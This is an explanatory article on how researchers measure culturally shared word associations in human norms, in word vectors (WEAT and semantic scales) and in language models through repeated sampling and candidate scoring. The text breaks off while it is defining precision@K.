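# Measuring culturally shared word associations in language models

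## What is a culturally shared association, and how is it measured in people?

A word association is a link that makes one word bring another to mind, as *table* brings *chair*. Almost everyone who speaks a language shares some of these links, but others are strong among people who grew up in one culture and weak or absent elsewhere. Psychologists have long collected word associations as evidence of how different groups understand the world. In the past few years, researchers have also given word association tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out which culture's associations the models reproduce. They judge the models against human answers, so their findings depend on who gave those answers and how.

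The usual example is the word *red*. Americans respond with *danger*, *stop* or *anger*, while Chinese people respond with words for happiness, celebration or luck, according to *ALIGN* (Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang, 2026), a study that trains language models on human associations. English speakers also differ among themselves. *From Word to World* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites British people who answer *anger*, from the idiom "to see red", and Australians who answer *bureaucracy*, from "red tape".

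Researchers pick such examples for their contrast, and the fuller lists are less clear-cut. Dai and colleagues chart sixteen responses to *red* for each of three English-speaking groups: Americans, the British, and Australians and New Zealanders together. The three groups share only a quarter of the charted responses: *blue*, *color*, *green* and *blood*. But a response that looks typical of one group may also appear in another. *Anger*, the supposedly British response, is also on the Australian and New Zealand list, and the American list has *angry*. *Danger* is missing from the American list.

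### Cues, responses and norms

In an association test, the *cue* is the word the researcher shows and the *response* is the word the person gives. In *free association*, people reply with the first words that come to mind. The instructions don't require any particular relation between cue and response, so a response can be an opposite, a synonym, a rhyme or a word from personal experience.

One person's responses are of limited use. Researchers therefore put the same cue to many people and count. A table of how often a group gave each response to each cue is a set of *association norms*, and the share of the group's responses to a cue that are a given word is that word's *associative strength*:

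strength of response *r* to cue *c* = (number of times the group gave *r* to *c*) ÷ (all the group's responses to *c*)

One early set of norms dates from 1910, when Kent and Rosanoff, in *A Study of Association in Insanity*, tabulated the replies of 1,000 people to each of 100 cues. These are some of the replies to *health*:

| Response to *health* | People out of 1,000 | Associative strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
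| sickness | 153 | 15.3% |
| strength | 112 | 11.2% |
| good | 94 | 9.4% |
| wealth | 76 | 7.6% |
| comfort | 26 | 2.6% |
| disease | 9 | 0.9% |

Kent and Rosanoff worked at a state hospital in New York and wanted a standard to compare psychiatric patients against. The experimenter read each cue aloud to a person who sat facing away and accepted a single word in reply. About half of the 1,000 participants worked in the state's hospitals as nurses, attendants or tradespeople, and nearly 150 were pupils at one New York City school. Many participants were from Ireland.

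Their main finding was that people's responses vary little. Of the 1,000 people, 800 responded to *dark* with one of seven words (*light*, *night*, *black*, *color*, *room*, *bright*, *gloomy*), and only 70 gave a word that nobody else gave. The number of different responses to a cue ranged from 72 for *needle* to 280 for *anger*. On average, about 92% of a person's responses were also given by at least one of the other 999. For many of the patients, more than half of the responses were not in the standard tables.

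Kent and Rosanoff also tried to sort the responses by their logical relation to the cue, but gave up because even experienced observers disagreed about ambiguous cases. The pair *health* and *wealth*, for example, could be classed as cause and effect, two things of the same rank, a remembered phrase, or a similarity of sound. Kent and Rosanoff used frequency instead because everyone could agree on it. Later norms did the same, which limits their use for studying culture, because they record how often people make a link but not why.

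### From shared responses to cultural schemas

A *cultural schema* is a pattern of linked expectations about a concept that members of a culture largely share. For example, Liu and colleagues list *nation*, *state*, *America* and *farm* among the responses to the English cue *country*. For its Chinese equivalent, they list the words for China, people, national flag, and "wealthy and powerful". The English responses mix the political and rural senses of the English word, while the Chinese responses combine a nation, its people and an aspiration for it.

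Psychologists took associations as evidence of schemas because much of what a culture shares seems like common sense to its members, who rarely write it down and may not be able to report it when a researcher asks. Free association avoids some of that difficulty because the person has no argument to make and little time to choose a presentable answer. If many people who have never met produce the same link under those conditions, it probably comes from something they have in common, and a cluster of such links around one cue outlines the schema.

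Lorand Szalay and James Deese built a research method on this reasoning. In *Subjective Meaning and Culture* (1978), they used word associations to study subjective meaning, their term for the perceptions, attitudes and frames of reference that a group shares, as distinct from dictionary meaning. They made some comparisons between cultures, but they mainly wanted to establish the technique. Szalay had earlier tested Korean, Colombian and American college students and found that the groups gave distinctly different responses.

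In a later experiment, *Demographic-Aware Word Associations*, Garimella, Banea and Mihalcea used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to survey people in India and the United States. They asked 400 people per country to respond to each of 286 cue words, then removed careless respondents and balanced the numbers of men and women. Both surveys were in English, so the responses did not need translating. The three most frequent responses to *health* were *wealth*, *good* and *fitness* in India, and *good*, *sick* and *care* in the United States. For *cheese*, they were *pizza*, *butter* and *bread* in India, and *cracker*, *swiss* and *cheddar* in the United States.

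Garimella and colleagues chose about a third of their cues because Indian and American writers use those words differently, which would exaggerate any contrast between the countries. But the contrast also holds for the 99 cues taken from Kent and Rosanoff's old list. For each cue, they set one respondent aside and checked whether that person's response was among the ten most frequent in a group. On the old cues, Indians' responses were in their own country's top ten 77% of the time, and Americans' were in theirs 82% of the time. The rate for the other country's top ten was between 55% and 60%. Men and women also matched their own sex's top ten (79% or 80%) more often than the other sex's (63% to 66%), but this gap was smaller than the one between countries.

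They then tried to guess each person's country. Each response counted as a vote for the country where it was more common, and the country with the most votes was the guess. With around 50 responses per person, the guess was right 94% of the time, both on the old cues and on the full set. The same procedure identified a person's sex only 60% of the time on the old cues. A single response is weak evidence of a person's country, since people match their own country's most frequent response only slightly more often than the other country's. The differences become clear when many responses are combined, so a test of a language model also needs many cues.

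Different responses may not reflect different outlooks. In Kent and Rosanoff's American sample, 76 in 1,000 people answered *health* with *wealth*, so the link is hardly peculiar to India, and a saying or a rhyme could account for some of it in either country. Idioms can also shape responses. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which Americans answer *green* with *envy*, from "green with envy", and Chinese people answer it with *hat*, because in Chinese a man who "wears a green hat" has an unfaithful wife. Both responses are culturally shared, but it would be a stretch to conclude that the two peoples hold different views about green. Association norms include both stock phrases and deeper expectations, and separating them takes other evidence, such as survey answers about people's values.

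Speakers of different languages also share many associations. Garimella and colleagues summarise a 1961 study in which the psychologist Rosenzweig compared responses to Kent and Rosanoff's cues in English, French, German and Italian. For any two of the languages, the most frequent responses agreed in almost half of the comparisons. All four are West European languages, so a wider sample might well show less agreement.

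### The Small World of Words

Most studies of language models take their human data from the Small World of Words (SWOW), an online project that collects free associations from volunteers in 20 languages. The project's data page, *Research resources*, lists finished norms for six of those languages: English, Dutch, Mandarin Chinese, German, Slovenian, and the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay.

The procedure is nearly the same in every language. A cue word appears on the screen, and the volunteer types the first three words it brings to mind, or presses a button if they don't know the cue or can't think of another word. The researchers ask volunteers to respond to the cue each time, not to their own previous response. Each volunteer sees 14 to 18 cues. Afterwards, the researchers correct spellings and exclude volunteers whose answers suggest they misunderstood the task, such as those who typed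 phrases or gave the same word for many cues.

Participants give three responses so that the test also captures weak associations. If most people think of *chair* first when they see *table*, a test that records only one response reveals little about what else they associate with *table*. With three responses, the strength of an association can be calculated as a share of people or as a share of responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 32 out of 100 participants responded *God* to *church*. That is 32% of people but, if everyone gave three responses, a little under 11% of responses (32 out of 300). SWOW publishes one file of strengths for first responses alone and another for all three together, and the two can rank the same words differently.

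The English norms, collected between 2011 and 2018, cover 12,292 cues with 100 respondents per cue. The Mandarin norms, collected between 2016 and 2023 from about 30,500 people, cover 10,024 cues with 55 respondents per cue. Mandarin respondents were native speakers of Mandarin or another Chinese dialect, and most lived in mainland China. Only about half of the English respondents were Americans. The others came mainly from Britain, Canada and Australia, so researchers studying American associations have to select the Americans first, as Liu and colleagues and Dai and colleagues did.

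Samples this small limit how precisely the norms can measure associations. When 55 people respond to a cue, one person more or less changes a word's share by almost two percentage points. The strongest responses can still be clear, but far down the list, where a word may have been given by only two or three people, the order is partly luck. Dividing the English data by country worsens the problem, because American respondents outnumber British ones by more than six to one in Dai and colleagues' selection.

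German is the newest language, added by Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026) in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*. They report responses to 5,877 cues, again with 55 people for each, and use them to compare languages. They counted which responses people give most often across all cues, which they treat as a sign of a word's importance in a culture. The word for money is in the top ten of all six languages with finished norms, and words for water and work are in five. The lists also differ, with music ranking second in German, higher than in any other language, and words for cute, teacher and game appearing only in the Mandarin top ten.

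Aeschbach and colleagues then turned five of the sets of norms (German, Dutch, English, Spanish and Mandarin) into networks. Each cue is a point, and an arrow runs from one cue to another if people gave the second as a response to the first. The more people gave that response, the stronger the arrow. To make the networks comparable, they kept 5,877 cues per language and 55 people per cue. They measured the number of arrows, the average strength of a word's connections, the average length of the shortest path between two words, and how often two neighbours of a word are also neighbours of each other. On each measure, every language came within 24% of the highest value. The German network has far more tight clusters than a random network of its size and far shorter paths than a regular grid. Mathematicians call this combination a small world, and the project is named after it.

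Aeschbach and colleagues suggest that the similarity has "a strong universal component", though they call the comparison preliminary. The similarity is weaker evidence of shared meaning than it may seem, because the four measures don't depend on *which* words are linked. Two networks could agree on all four without having a single link in common. The researchers also chose as cues the words that people mention most in each language, rather than matching cues by translation. One can reasonably infer that the overall shape of a network is a poor place to look for cultural differences. If cultures differ, it will be in particular links, such as the one from *red* to luck, and a test has to examine those one cue at a time.

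### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

The norms record a respondent's language and often a country, and researchers infer culture from the two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they approximate cultures by their main spoken language. This works tolerably for cultures as different as those of the United States and China, and less well elsewhere. Three quarters of the German-language respondents named the German of Germany as their native variety, and nearly 15% named that of Switzerland or Liechtenstein, yet the norms combine them all. Dai and colleagues treat Australia and New Zealand as one culture, partly because each had few participants.

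A second difficulty in comparing across languages is that a word and its translation can differ in meaning. The English cue *country* can mean countryside but its Chinese translation cannot, so *farm* appears only on the English list, regardless of how Americans and Chinese people think of farms. Garimella and colleagues avoided this problem by testing in English in both the United States and India, but their Indian respondents were people who did paid online work in English, a small and unusual part of India's population.

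The volunteers also differ from the general population. In the German data, 71% of respondents were women, and 65% of those who stated their education had a degree, compared with about a third of adults in Germany. The English volunteers were also mostly women and highly educated. Data collection took years (2012 to 2025 for German), and Aeschbach and colleagues did not test whether associations shifted in that time.

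People within a culture often give different responses to the same cue. On Kent and Rosanoff's cues, Garimella and colleagues found that an average of 24% of people gave the most frequent response and 7% gave the third most frequent. Some of this variation reflects response style. Among 49 people whom Kent and Rosanoff identified as tending to respond with opposites, 47% answered *health* with *sickness*, compared with 8% of 73 people who tended to respond with definitions. A set of norms therefore describes a distribution of responses across many people, and may not resemble the responses of any one of them. Anthropologists developed cultural consensus theory, a mathematical account of agreement within groups, to address how much agreement a shared culture requires.

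### Language models in brief

Associations also appear in writing. Before large language models existed, researchers looked for them there mainly with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a word by the words that appear near it. A language model also learns from text, but researchers can test it with a cue, much as they would test a person.

The model works with *tokens*, which are whole words or parts of words. A common word like *red* is usually one token, while a long one like *bureaucracy* may be several. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. For example, after "When people hear the word red, they think of", the model might give *blue* a probability of 20% and *danger* 5% (the figures are invented). The probability of a two-token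 word is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of its second token given the first. Long words therefore tend to get lower probabilities, which matters when a researcher ranks possible responses.

Researchers can read associations directly from the probabilities, or have the program draw tokens at random according to them and collect the replies. In the second case, a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the invented example, *blue* is four times as likely as *danger* at temperature 1, sixteen times as likely at 0.5, and twice as likely at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most probable token every time. A low temperature can therefore make a model appear to have a single fixed association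 with a word when its probabilities are spread over many.

These probabilities look like associative strengths, and researchers often compare the two. But a strength of 20% means that a fifth of the responses from a group of people were that word, whereas a probability of 20% comes from one program trained on text by a vast number of writers from many places. The probability also changes with the wording of the sentence before it. Researchers need to test whether it can stand for the share of a population.

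The kind of model a study uses also matters. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may add another question, since lists of questions are common in its training data. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further on requests and suitable replies, so it answers the question. That training can also change which words the model is likely to produce. Dai and colleagues gave a sentence to complete to the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two small 2024 models from the American company Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. Liu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models, so the extra training is one possible reason where the two studies disagree.

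## What can word vectors show about a culture's associations?

Word vectors became popular after 2013 with word2vec, a program that learns these lists of numbers from large collections of text. Large language models have since replaced stand-alone word vectors in most language software, but researchers still use some of the measurements devised for word vectors.

### How a vector records an association

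Word2vec starts by giving every word a vector of arbitrary numbers, usually about 300. It then moves through a collection of text, or *corpus*, and at each position predicts a word from the few words on either side. After each prediction, it adjusts the vectors slightly so that the right word would have been more likely. Over billions of words, these adjustments bring the vectors of words that appear in similar contexts closer together. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) gives the example that *doctor* and *lawyer* can end up close together even if no sentence contains both, because each appears near words like *work* and *office*.

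The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Vectors pick up associations through repetition. Each time *banker* appears in a context that also suits *affluent* or *moneyed*, its vector moves slightly towards theirs, and *nanny* moves towards *needy* and *destitute* in the same way. These small movements add up if many writers make the same association.

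The share of people who answer *table* with *chair* can differ from the share who answer *chair* with *table*, but the cosine between the two words is the same in both directions, so it doesn't measure associative strength. The vectors of opposites such as *rich* and *poor* can also be close, because the words appear in similar sentences. Researchers therefore tend to compare cosines, for example by checking whether a word is closer to *rich* than to *poor*.

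### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) turned this kind of comparison into a formal test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). *Embedding* is another name for a word vector or a set of them. WEAT is based on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into categories. If a person sorts faster when flowers and pleasant words share a button, psychologists infer that the person associates the two. WEAT uses cosines instead of reaction times.

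The researcher needs four lists: two of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association score of one target word *w* is the difference between two averages:

*s*(*w*) = (average cosine of *w* with the pleasant words) − (average cosine of *w* with the unpleasant words)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *rose* has a cosine of 0.50 with *love* and 0.40 with *peace*, but 0.30 with *filth* and 0.20 with *death*. The averages are 0.45 and 0.25, so the score for *rose* is 0.20. The same calculation for three more words might give these results:

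| Target word | Average cosine with pleasant words | Average cosine with unpleasant words | Score *s* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rose | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| tulip | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| wasp | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| flea | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

The *effect size* expresses how far apart the two groups of target words are:

effect size = (average *s* of the flowers − average *s* of the insects) ÷ (standard deviation of *s* over all the target words)

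Here the flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.15, a gap of 0.30. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the four scores vary, is about 0.16. The effect size is therefore about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2.

To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher divides the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the original. Two lists of two words allow only six divisions, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in six, whereas two lists of eight words allow 12,870 divisions.

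Caliskan and colleagues applied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to vectors that another group had trained on 840 billion words of web text. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. People who took the Implicit Association Test showed the same link between gender and careers, with an effect size of 0.72. The larger WEAT figure doesn't mean that the web is more biased than those people, because the human effect size depends on how much people vary, while WEAT's depends on how much words vary.

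A large WEAT effect size can also come from tiny differences in cosine similarity. If every score in the invented example were divided by ten, the effect size would still be 1.9, though the vectors would barely distinguish flowers from insects. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with the test because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that it systematically overestimates bias.

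Caliskan and colleagues also compared the vectors with employment statistics. For 50 occupations, they calculated how much closer the occupation's name was to words for women than to words for men. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in the occupation who were women (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Some of what a vector test detects may therefore be facts about a society that writers often mention rather than attitudes they hold, an ambiguity that association norms share.

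### Placing words on a scale from poor to rich

WEAT gives one number for two groups of words. Kozlowski and colleagues instead placed individual words on a scale, to study what Americans regard as marks of social class. They subtracted the vector of *poor* from the vector of *rich* to get an arrow pointing from poverty to wealth. The words in any single pair have other meanings (food can be rich, and eyesight poor), so the researchers averaged the arrows from 42 pairs, including *affluent* and *destitute*, and *luxurious* and *threadbare*. A word's position on the scale is the cosine between its vector and the average arrow. Among sports, golf and tennis were on the rich side, boxing was on the poor side, and baseball and basketball were near the middle.

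Such positions were checked against people's opinions in a survey of 398 Americans on Mechanical Turk, who rated 59 words for class, gender and race. The words included foods, sports, occupations, types of music and first names. In a typical question, respondents rated how working class or upper class a steak is, from 0 to 100. The table gives the correlations between the average ratings and the words' positions in three sets of vectors.

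| Corpus | Class | Gender | Race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books scanned by Google, 2000–2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News articles | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The match is good for gender and moderate for class. For race, it depends heavily on the corpus. News articles reproduce racial associations fairly well, but a researcher with only the scanned books from the same country would have concluded that these associations were faint. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest this is because the books include much technical writing with little racial content, and because *black* and *white* also name colours.

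The vectors also match people's associations more closely when those associations are stronger. Kozlowski and colleagues took pairs of words that people had rated differently on race, and checked whether the news vectors put each pair in the same order. The vectors matched people's order for 95% of the pairs of first names, but for only 55% of the pairs of clothes, whose ratings had differed only slightly. Chance alone would give 50%.

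The method was appealing because it could measure the associations of people no longer alive to answer a survey. Kozlowski and colleagues first tested it on the 1950s, for which they had college students' ratings of 349 words on 20 scales, such as *good* to *bad* and *soft* to *hard*. The ratings correlated positively with vectors trained on books from that decade on all 20 scales, and the correlation was above 0.60 on six of them.

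Kozlowski and colleagues then trained separate vectors for each decade of the 20th century. The scales for cultivation, morality and education pointed in similar directions throughout, but education moved much closer to wealth. Early in the century, education was associated with wealth only through its association with refinement. By the 1990s, it was associated with wealth independently. Individual words moved more. On a scale from worker to owner, *lords*, *governor* and *bishop* were near the owner's end at the start of the century, but *speculator* and *mogul* had replaced them by the end. *Patient* and *expectancy* were by then far towards the worker's end, for no obvious reason. The researchers note that one can always think up an explanation for a result like this, and that it may be a fluke.

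### Comparing languages

Comparing cultures that speak different languages is harder because the program learns each language's vectors separately. The numbers in a French vector have no fixed relation to those in an English one, so the cosine between them doesn't measure how related the two words are.

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 everyday meanings across 41 languages, using vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. For each pair of languages, they took a word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language and looked up their translations in the other. They then correlated the word's cosine similarities to its neighbours with the corresponding similarities in the other language. They repeated this in the opposite direction and averaged the two correlations to measure the words'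 alignment. In English, for example, *beautiful* has cosines of 0.55 with *colourful*, 0.53 with *love* and 0.51 with *delicate*. The French *beau* has cosines of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 with the translations of those words, which lowers the alignment.

Words for numbers, units of time and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. *Food* scored 0.42, *dog* 0.37 and *sad* 0.32, while *feather* and *branch* scored only 0.12. Thompson and colleagues had reasoned that concrete words should align best if words simply label things everyone perceives, but concreteness made no detectable difference. They attribute the high scores to the tight structure of some topics. For example, *five* is related to *ten* in much the same way wherever people count in tens.

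Even two sets of English vectors, trained on different corpora, aligned at only 0.53 on average. Much of the apparent disagreement between languages in the scores must therefore come from the texts and the training. Human judgements support the measure only modestly, since its correlation with people's ratings of how similar two translations are was 0.33 for Dutch and English and 0.29 for Japanese and English.

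The pattern of the differences is better evidence that culture plays a role. Thompson and colleagues compared the societies that speak these languages on 92 non-linguistic traits, such as how people get their food. The more traits two societies shared, the better their words aligned, even after allowing for geographical distance and common linguistic ancestry. Random error would not produce this pattern. But similar societies might write similar encyclopedias, which would. The main findings also held for vectors trained on film and television subtitles, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

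Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, add evidence that depends less on translation. Besides Wikipedia in 35 languages, they used essays that 38,500 native speakers of those languages wrote in English for a test. Again, meanings differed more between groups that were culturally and geographically further apart. But concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones, contrary to what Thompson and colleagues found, so it remains unclear which kind varies more.

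### A cross-lingual comparison of emotion words

In *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) compare whole scales, rather than single words, between languages. They started from published ratings of Polish, English and French words for *valence* (how pleasant the word is) and *arousal* (how stirring it is). For Polish and English, they also had ratings of *dominance* (how much the word suggests being in control). They then used a statistical procedure, rather than chosen pairs of opposites, to find the direction in each language's vectors that best predicts the ratings.

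The researchers compared the directions in a shared space, using sets of vectors that earlier researchers had aligned by rotating one language's vectors until known translations lay as close together as possible. The cosine between two languages' directions measures how similarly the languages organise that kind of feeling, and a cosine of 1 means they organise it identically. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals.

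| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | no French ratings |

Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared and that the languages differ more on arousal and dominance. The English and Polish figures support this conclusion. The French figures give it little support, because Polish and French are about equally similar on valence and arousal. The French direction is also fitted to about 1,000 rated words, compared with over 13,500 for English. A direction fitted to fewer words is less precise, which would lower the cosine even if the two cultures felt the same way.

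They then searched for clusters of words that lay along the difference between two directions. In the comparison of Polish with English for arousal, the Polish side had words for killing and illness, and the English side had words for decoration, the arts and sightseeing. In the comparison of French with English, the French side had words for family members and for longing and sorrow.

Sikora and colleagues treat such lists as hypotheses for later studies with people, not as evidence of national character. Other clusters consisted of Polish towns, American counties or Quebec surnames, which reflect the corpora rather than people's feelings. An English cluster for valence contained *unblock*, *indeffed* and *evading*, apparently the jargon of Wikipedia administrators who ban disruptive editors.

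### How far the results depend on the method

The choice of words affects all of these tests. When Kozlowski and colleagues built their scale of wealth from a single pair of opposites, its correlation with the survey averaged only about 0.2. Adding pairs raised the correlation, though pairs beyond the tenth added little. With all 42 pairs, changing which rich word was matched with which poor word made almost no difference.

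*[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a reproduction of an earlier study of such lists, examines less reassuring claims that results shift with the words on a list, their order and pairing, and how similar they are in meaning. List length may explain part of the disagreement. One odd pair has little effect among 42, but the lists of names, careers and family words in the WEAT example above had only eight words each.

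Word lists also reflect the culture of the people who wrote them. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes an attempt to translate WEAT's lists into six languages. Four of the ten tests had to be dropped because they relied on American first names that were mostly missing from the other languages' vectors. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) extended the lists to 24 languages and found human translations more suitable than machine translations. However, few of its results were statistically significant, and it calls WEAT "an inconsistent metric". In *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022) wrote culturally adapted lists and tested 16 sets of vectors and models in nine languages. The strength of the associations still varied between languages.

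Even with perfect word lists, the vectors describe a corpus, not a population. Poor and marginalised Americans wrote few of the books Google scanned, so Kozlowski and colleagues limit their conclusions to a "literary public". They add that the vectors average out differences between groups within the country. Caliskan and colleagues caution that web text represents no single population and may be disproportionately American. Researchers can divide the Small World of Words norms by respondents' country, but they often don't know who wrote a web page. A vector for *red* trained on English web pages therefore mixes the associations of Americans, Britons, Australians and everyone else who writes in English.

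Word vectors don't capture what people don't write down. Thompson and colleagues point out that what people learn about dogs from living with them affects the vector for *dog* only if they write about it. This is a serious limitation for studying cultural schemas, which people rarely spell out.

Aligning two languages' word vectors by rotation can hide cultural differences or create false ones. The rotation affects only comparisons across languages. It doesn't change the angles between words of the same language, so the Chinese word for red stays as close to the Chinese word for luck as it was before. Because the procedure pulls translations together, it may cancel a real difference that runs through much of the vocabulary. If the two sets of vectors have different shapes, no rotation can make them match, and the remaining mismatch may look like a cultural difference. Sikora and colleagues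 expect the most trouble with idioms and culturally specific terms, which are often what researchers studying culture most want to compare. The neighbourhood method of Thompson and colleagues needs no rotation, but it does need a good dictionary.

### What researchers still use

WEAT has not transferred well to newer models, which compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found that associations in these models were weaker, and some were the reverse of people's. Training on several languages at once had a similar effect.

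Scales built from pairs of opposites have held up better. A large language model also stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used these vectors to place 301 words on 28 scales. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the words' positions correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, applied the method to the inner layers of Meta's Llama 3 models and found correlations from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8, with similar results for Alibaba's Qwen3. Both studies used ratings only from Americans, so they don't show whether Qwen3, a Chinese company's model, would match Chinese ratings just as well or better. Testing that would take ratings from both countries.

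## How is a language model given a word association test?

A word association test measures which words a cue brings to mind, whereas word vectors show how close two words are. Researchers give the test to a language model in two main ways. In *repeated sampling*, they prompt the model many times with the same cue and treat the replies as if they came from a group of people. In *candidate scoring*, they give the model a sentence to complete and rank a list of possible responses by the probability the model assigns to each. The choice of method matters because a model can rank a group's responses well and still give almost none of them when prompted for a word.

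### Repeated sampling

The LLM World of Words is a large public collection of associations from models. To build it, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, took the 12,282 English cues of the Small World of Words (SWOW) and put them to three models. These were Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, Llama 3.1 8B, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the American company Anthropic. (The 7B in a name means about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

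The prompt is a request for the first three words the model associates with the cue, separated by commas and with no other text. It includes one example, with *sea* as the input and *water*, *beach* and *sun* as the output. Abramski and colleagues ran the prompt 100 times for each cue to match SWOW's 100 respondents per cue. Associative strength is then calculated the same way as for people.

They cleaned the human and model responses in the same way, by removing articles, making plurals singular, changing British spellings to American ones and deleting responses that repeated the cue. This left 11,545 cues. They did not remove nonsense, because no rule identifies it reliably. For example, Mistral often responded with the words *input* and *output*, which appear in the prompt. *Input* is a sensible response to *feedback* but not to *monkey*.

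Across all the cues, people gave 116,640 different responses, Llama 105,367, Mistral 41,369 and Haiku 15,275. People's responses also linked 1.16 million different pairs of words, about fifteen times as many as Haiku's.

Llama's total looks close to the human one, but it may depend heavily on the temperature setting, which controls how random the replies are. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, report that neither the paper nor its code gives the temperature, and that they asked for it without success. Their own trials suggested that it was not the usual default of 1. Researchers still use the collection, and *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with SWOW. Without the temperature, researchers can't tell how much of the variety in a model's replies comes from the model and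 how much from the setting.

Researchers count a model's replies instead of using its probabilities directly because companies often don't release the full probabilities, and the most probable tokens may not be words. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, first tried to read associations from the probabilities, but found many fragments, such as "un" and "ther", among the most probable tokens. They went back to prompting because turning these fragments into whole words would have required guesswork.

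### Candidate scoring

Dai and colleagues avoid the problem of fragments by starting from whole words. They doubted that giving a model the human task directly could capture the variation within a cultural group, so they gave base models an unfinished sentence instead: "When 'red' is mentioned, people often think of the following words:". They then calculated how likely each candidate word was to appear within the next few tokens.

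For a candidate *a* that consists of *t* tokens, the score is

*P*(*a*) = max over *m* of (1/*t*) × [*p*(*m*, *a*₁) + *p*(*m* + 1, *a*₂) + … + *p*(*m* + *t* − 1, *aₜ*)]

Here *p*(*m*, *a*₁) is the probability of the candidate's first token at position *m* after the sentence, and the candidate must fit within a window of *k* positions. The program slides the candidate along the window, averages the probabilities of its tokens at each place, and keeps the highest average. The window allows for filler, such as "I think", before the first real response. Dai and colleagues set the model to produce five tokens, so the window was presumably five positions long.

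The following example has invented probabilities and a window of three positions. It assumes that *danger* is one token and *bureaucracy* is two.

| Token | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| danger | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| bureau | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| cracy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.030 |

*Danger* scores 0.08, its highest single probability. *Bureaucracy* can start at position 1, where its two probabilities average 0.0015, or at position 2, where they average (0.010 + 0.030) ÷ 2 = 0.02. It scores 0.02, the higher average. Multiplying 0.010 by 0.030 instead of averaging them would have given 0.0003.

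Averaging the probabilities of a word's tokens keeps long words from ranking low just because they are long, but it can also overrate them. A two-token word scores at least half the probability of its likelier token, even if the other token is very unlikely to appear next to it. If the model were about to write *bureau* in the sense of an office, *bureaucracy* would also rise in the ranking because it shares that token.

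The candidate list is the set of possible responses that the program ranks. Dai and colleagues' example list for *red* contains *anger*, *blood*, *bureaucracy*, *color*, *stop*, *blue* and *yellow*, a mixture of responses from different groups. They don't explain how they assembled the full lists or how many of the words nobody had given as a response. A short list of human responses would make the test much easier than a long list of ordinary words.

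Candidate scoring ranks every candidate, including words the model would hardly ever write, and does not require a set of 100 replies. But it works only if the researcher can see the model's probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

The two procedures also differ in whose associations they request. The LLM World of Words prompt treats the model as a respondent and asks for the words "you associate" with the cue, while Dai and colleagues' test has the model continue a sentence about what "people often think of". A model could have learned that people link *red* with *anger* and still not produce *anger* when asked for its own associations. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness of prompting, that a model has to interpret the instructions and its replies may therefore reflect a judgement about words as well as the associations it has learned.

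### Comparing a model's list with people's

Both procedures can produce a ranked list of words, which researchers compare with human responses to the same cue, ordered from strongest to weakest. They use several measures, each of which depends on *K*, the number of words considered from the top of the model's list.

The simplest is *precision@K*, the overlap between the top of the two lists:

precision@*K* = (how many of the model's first *K* words are among the *K* strongest human responses) ÷ *K*

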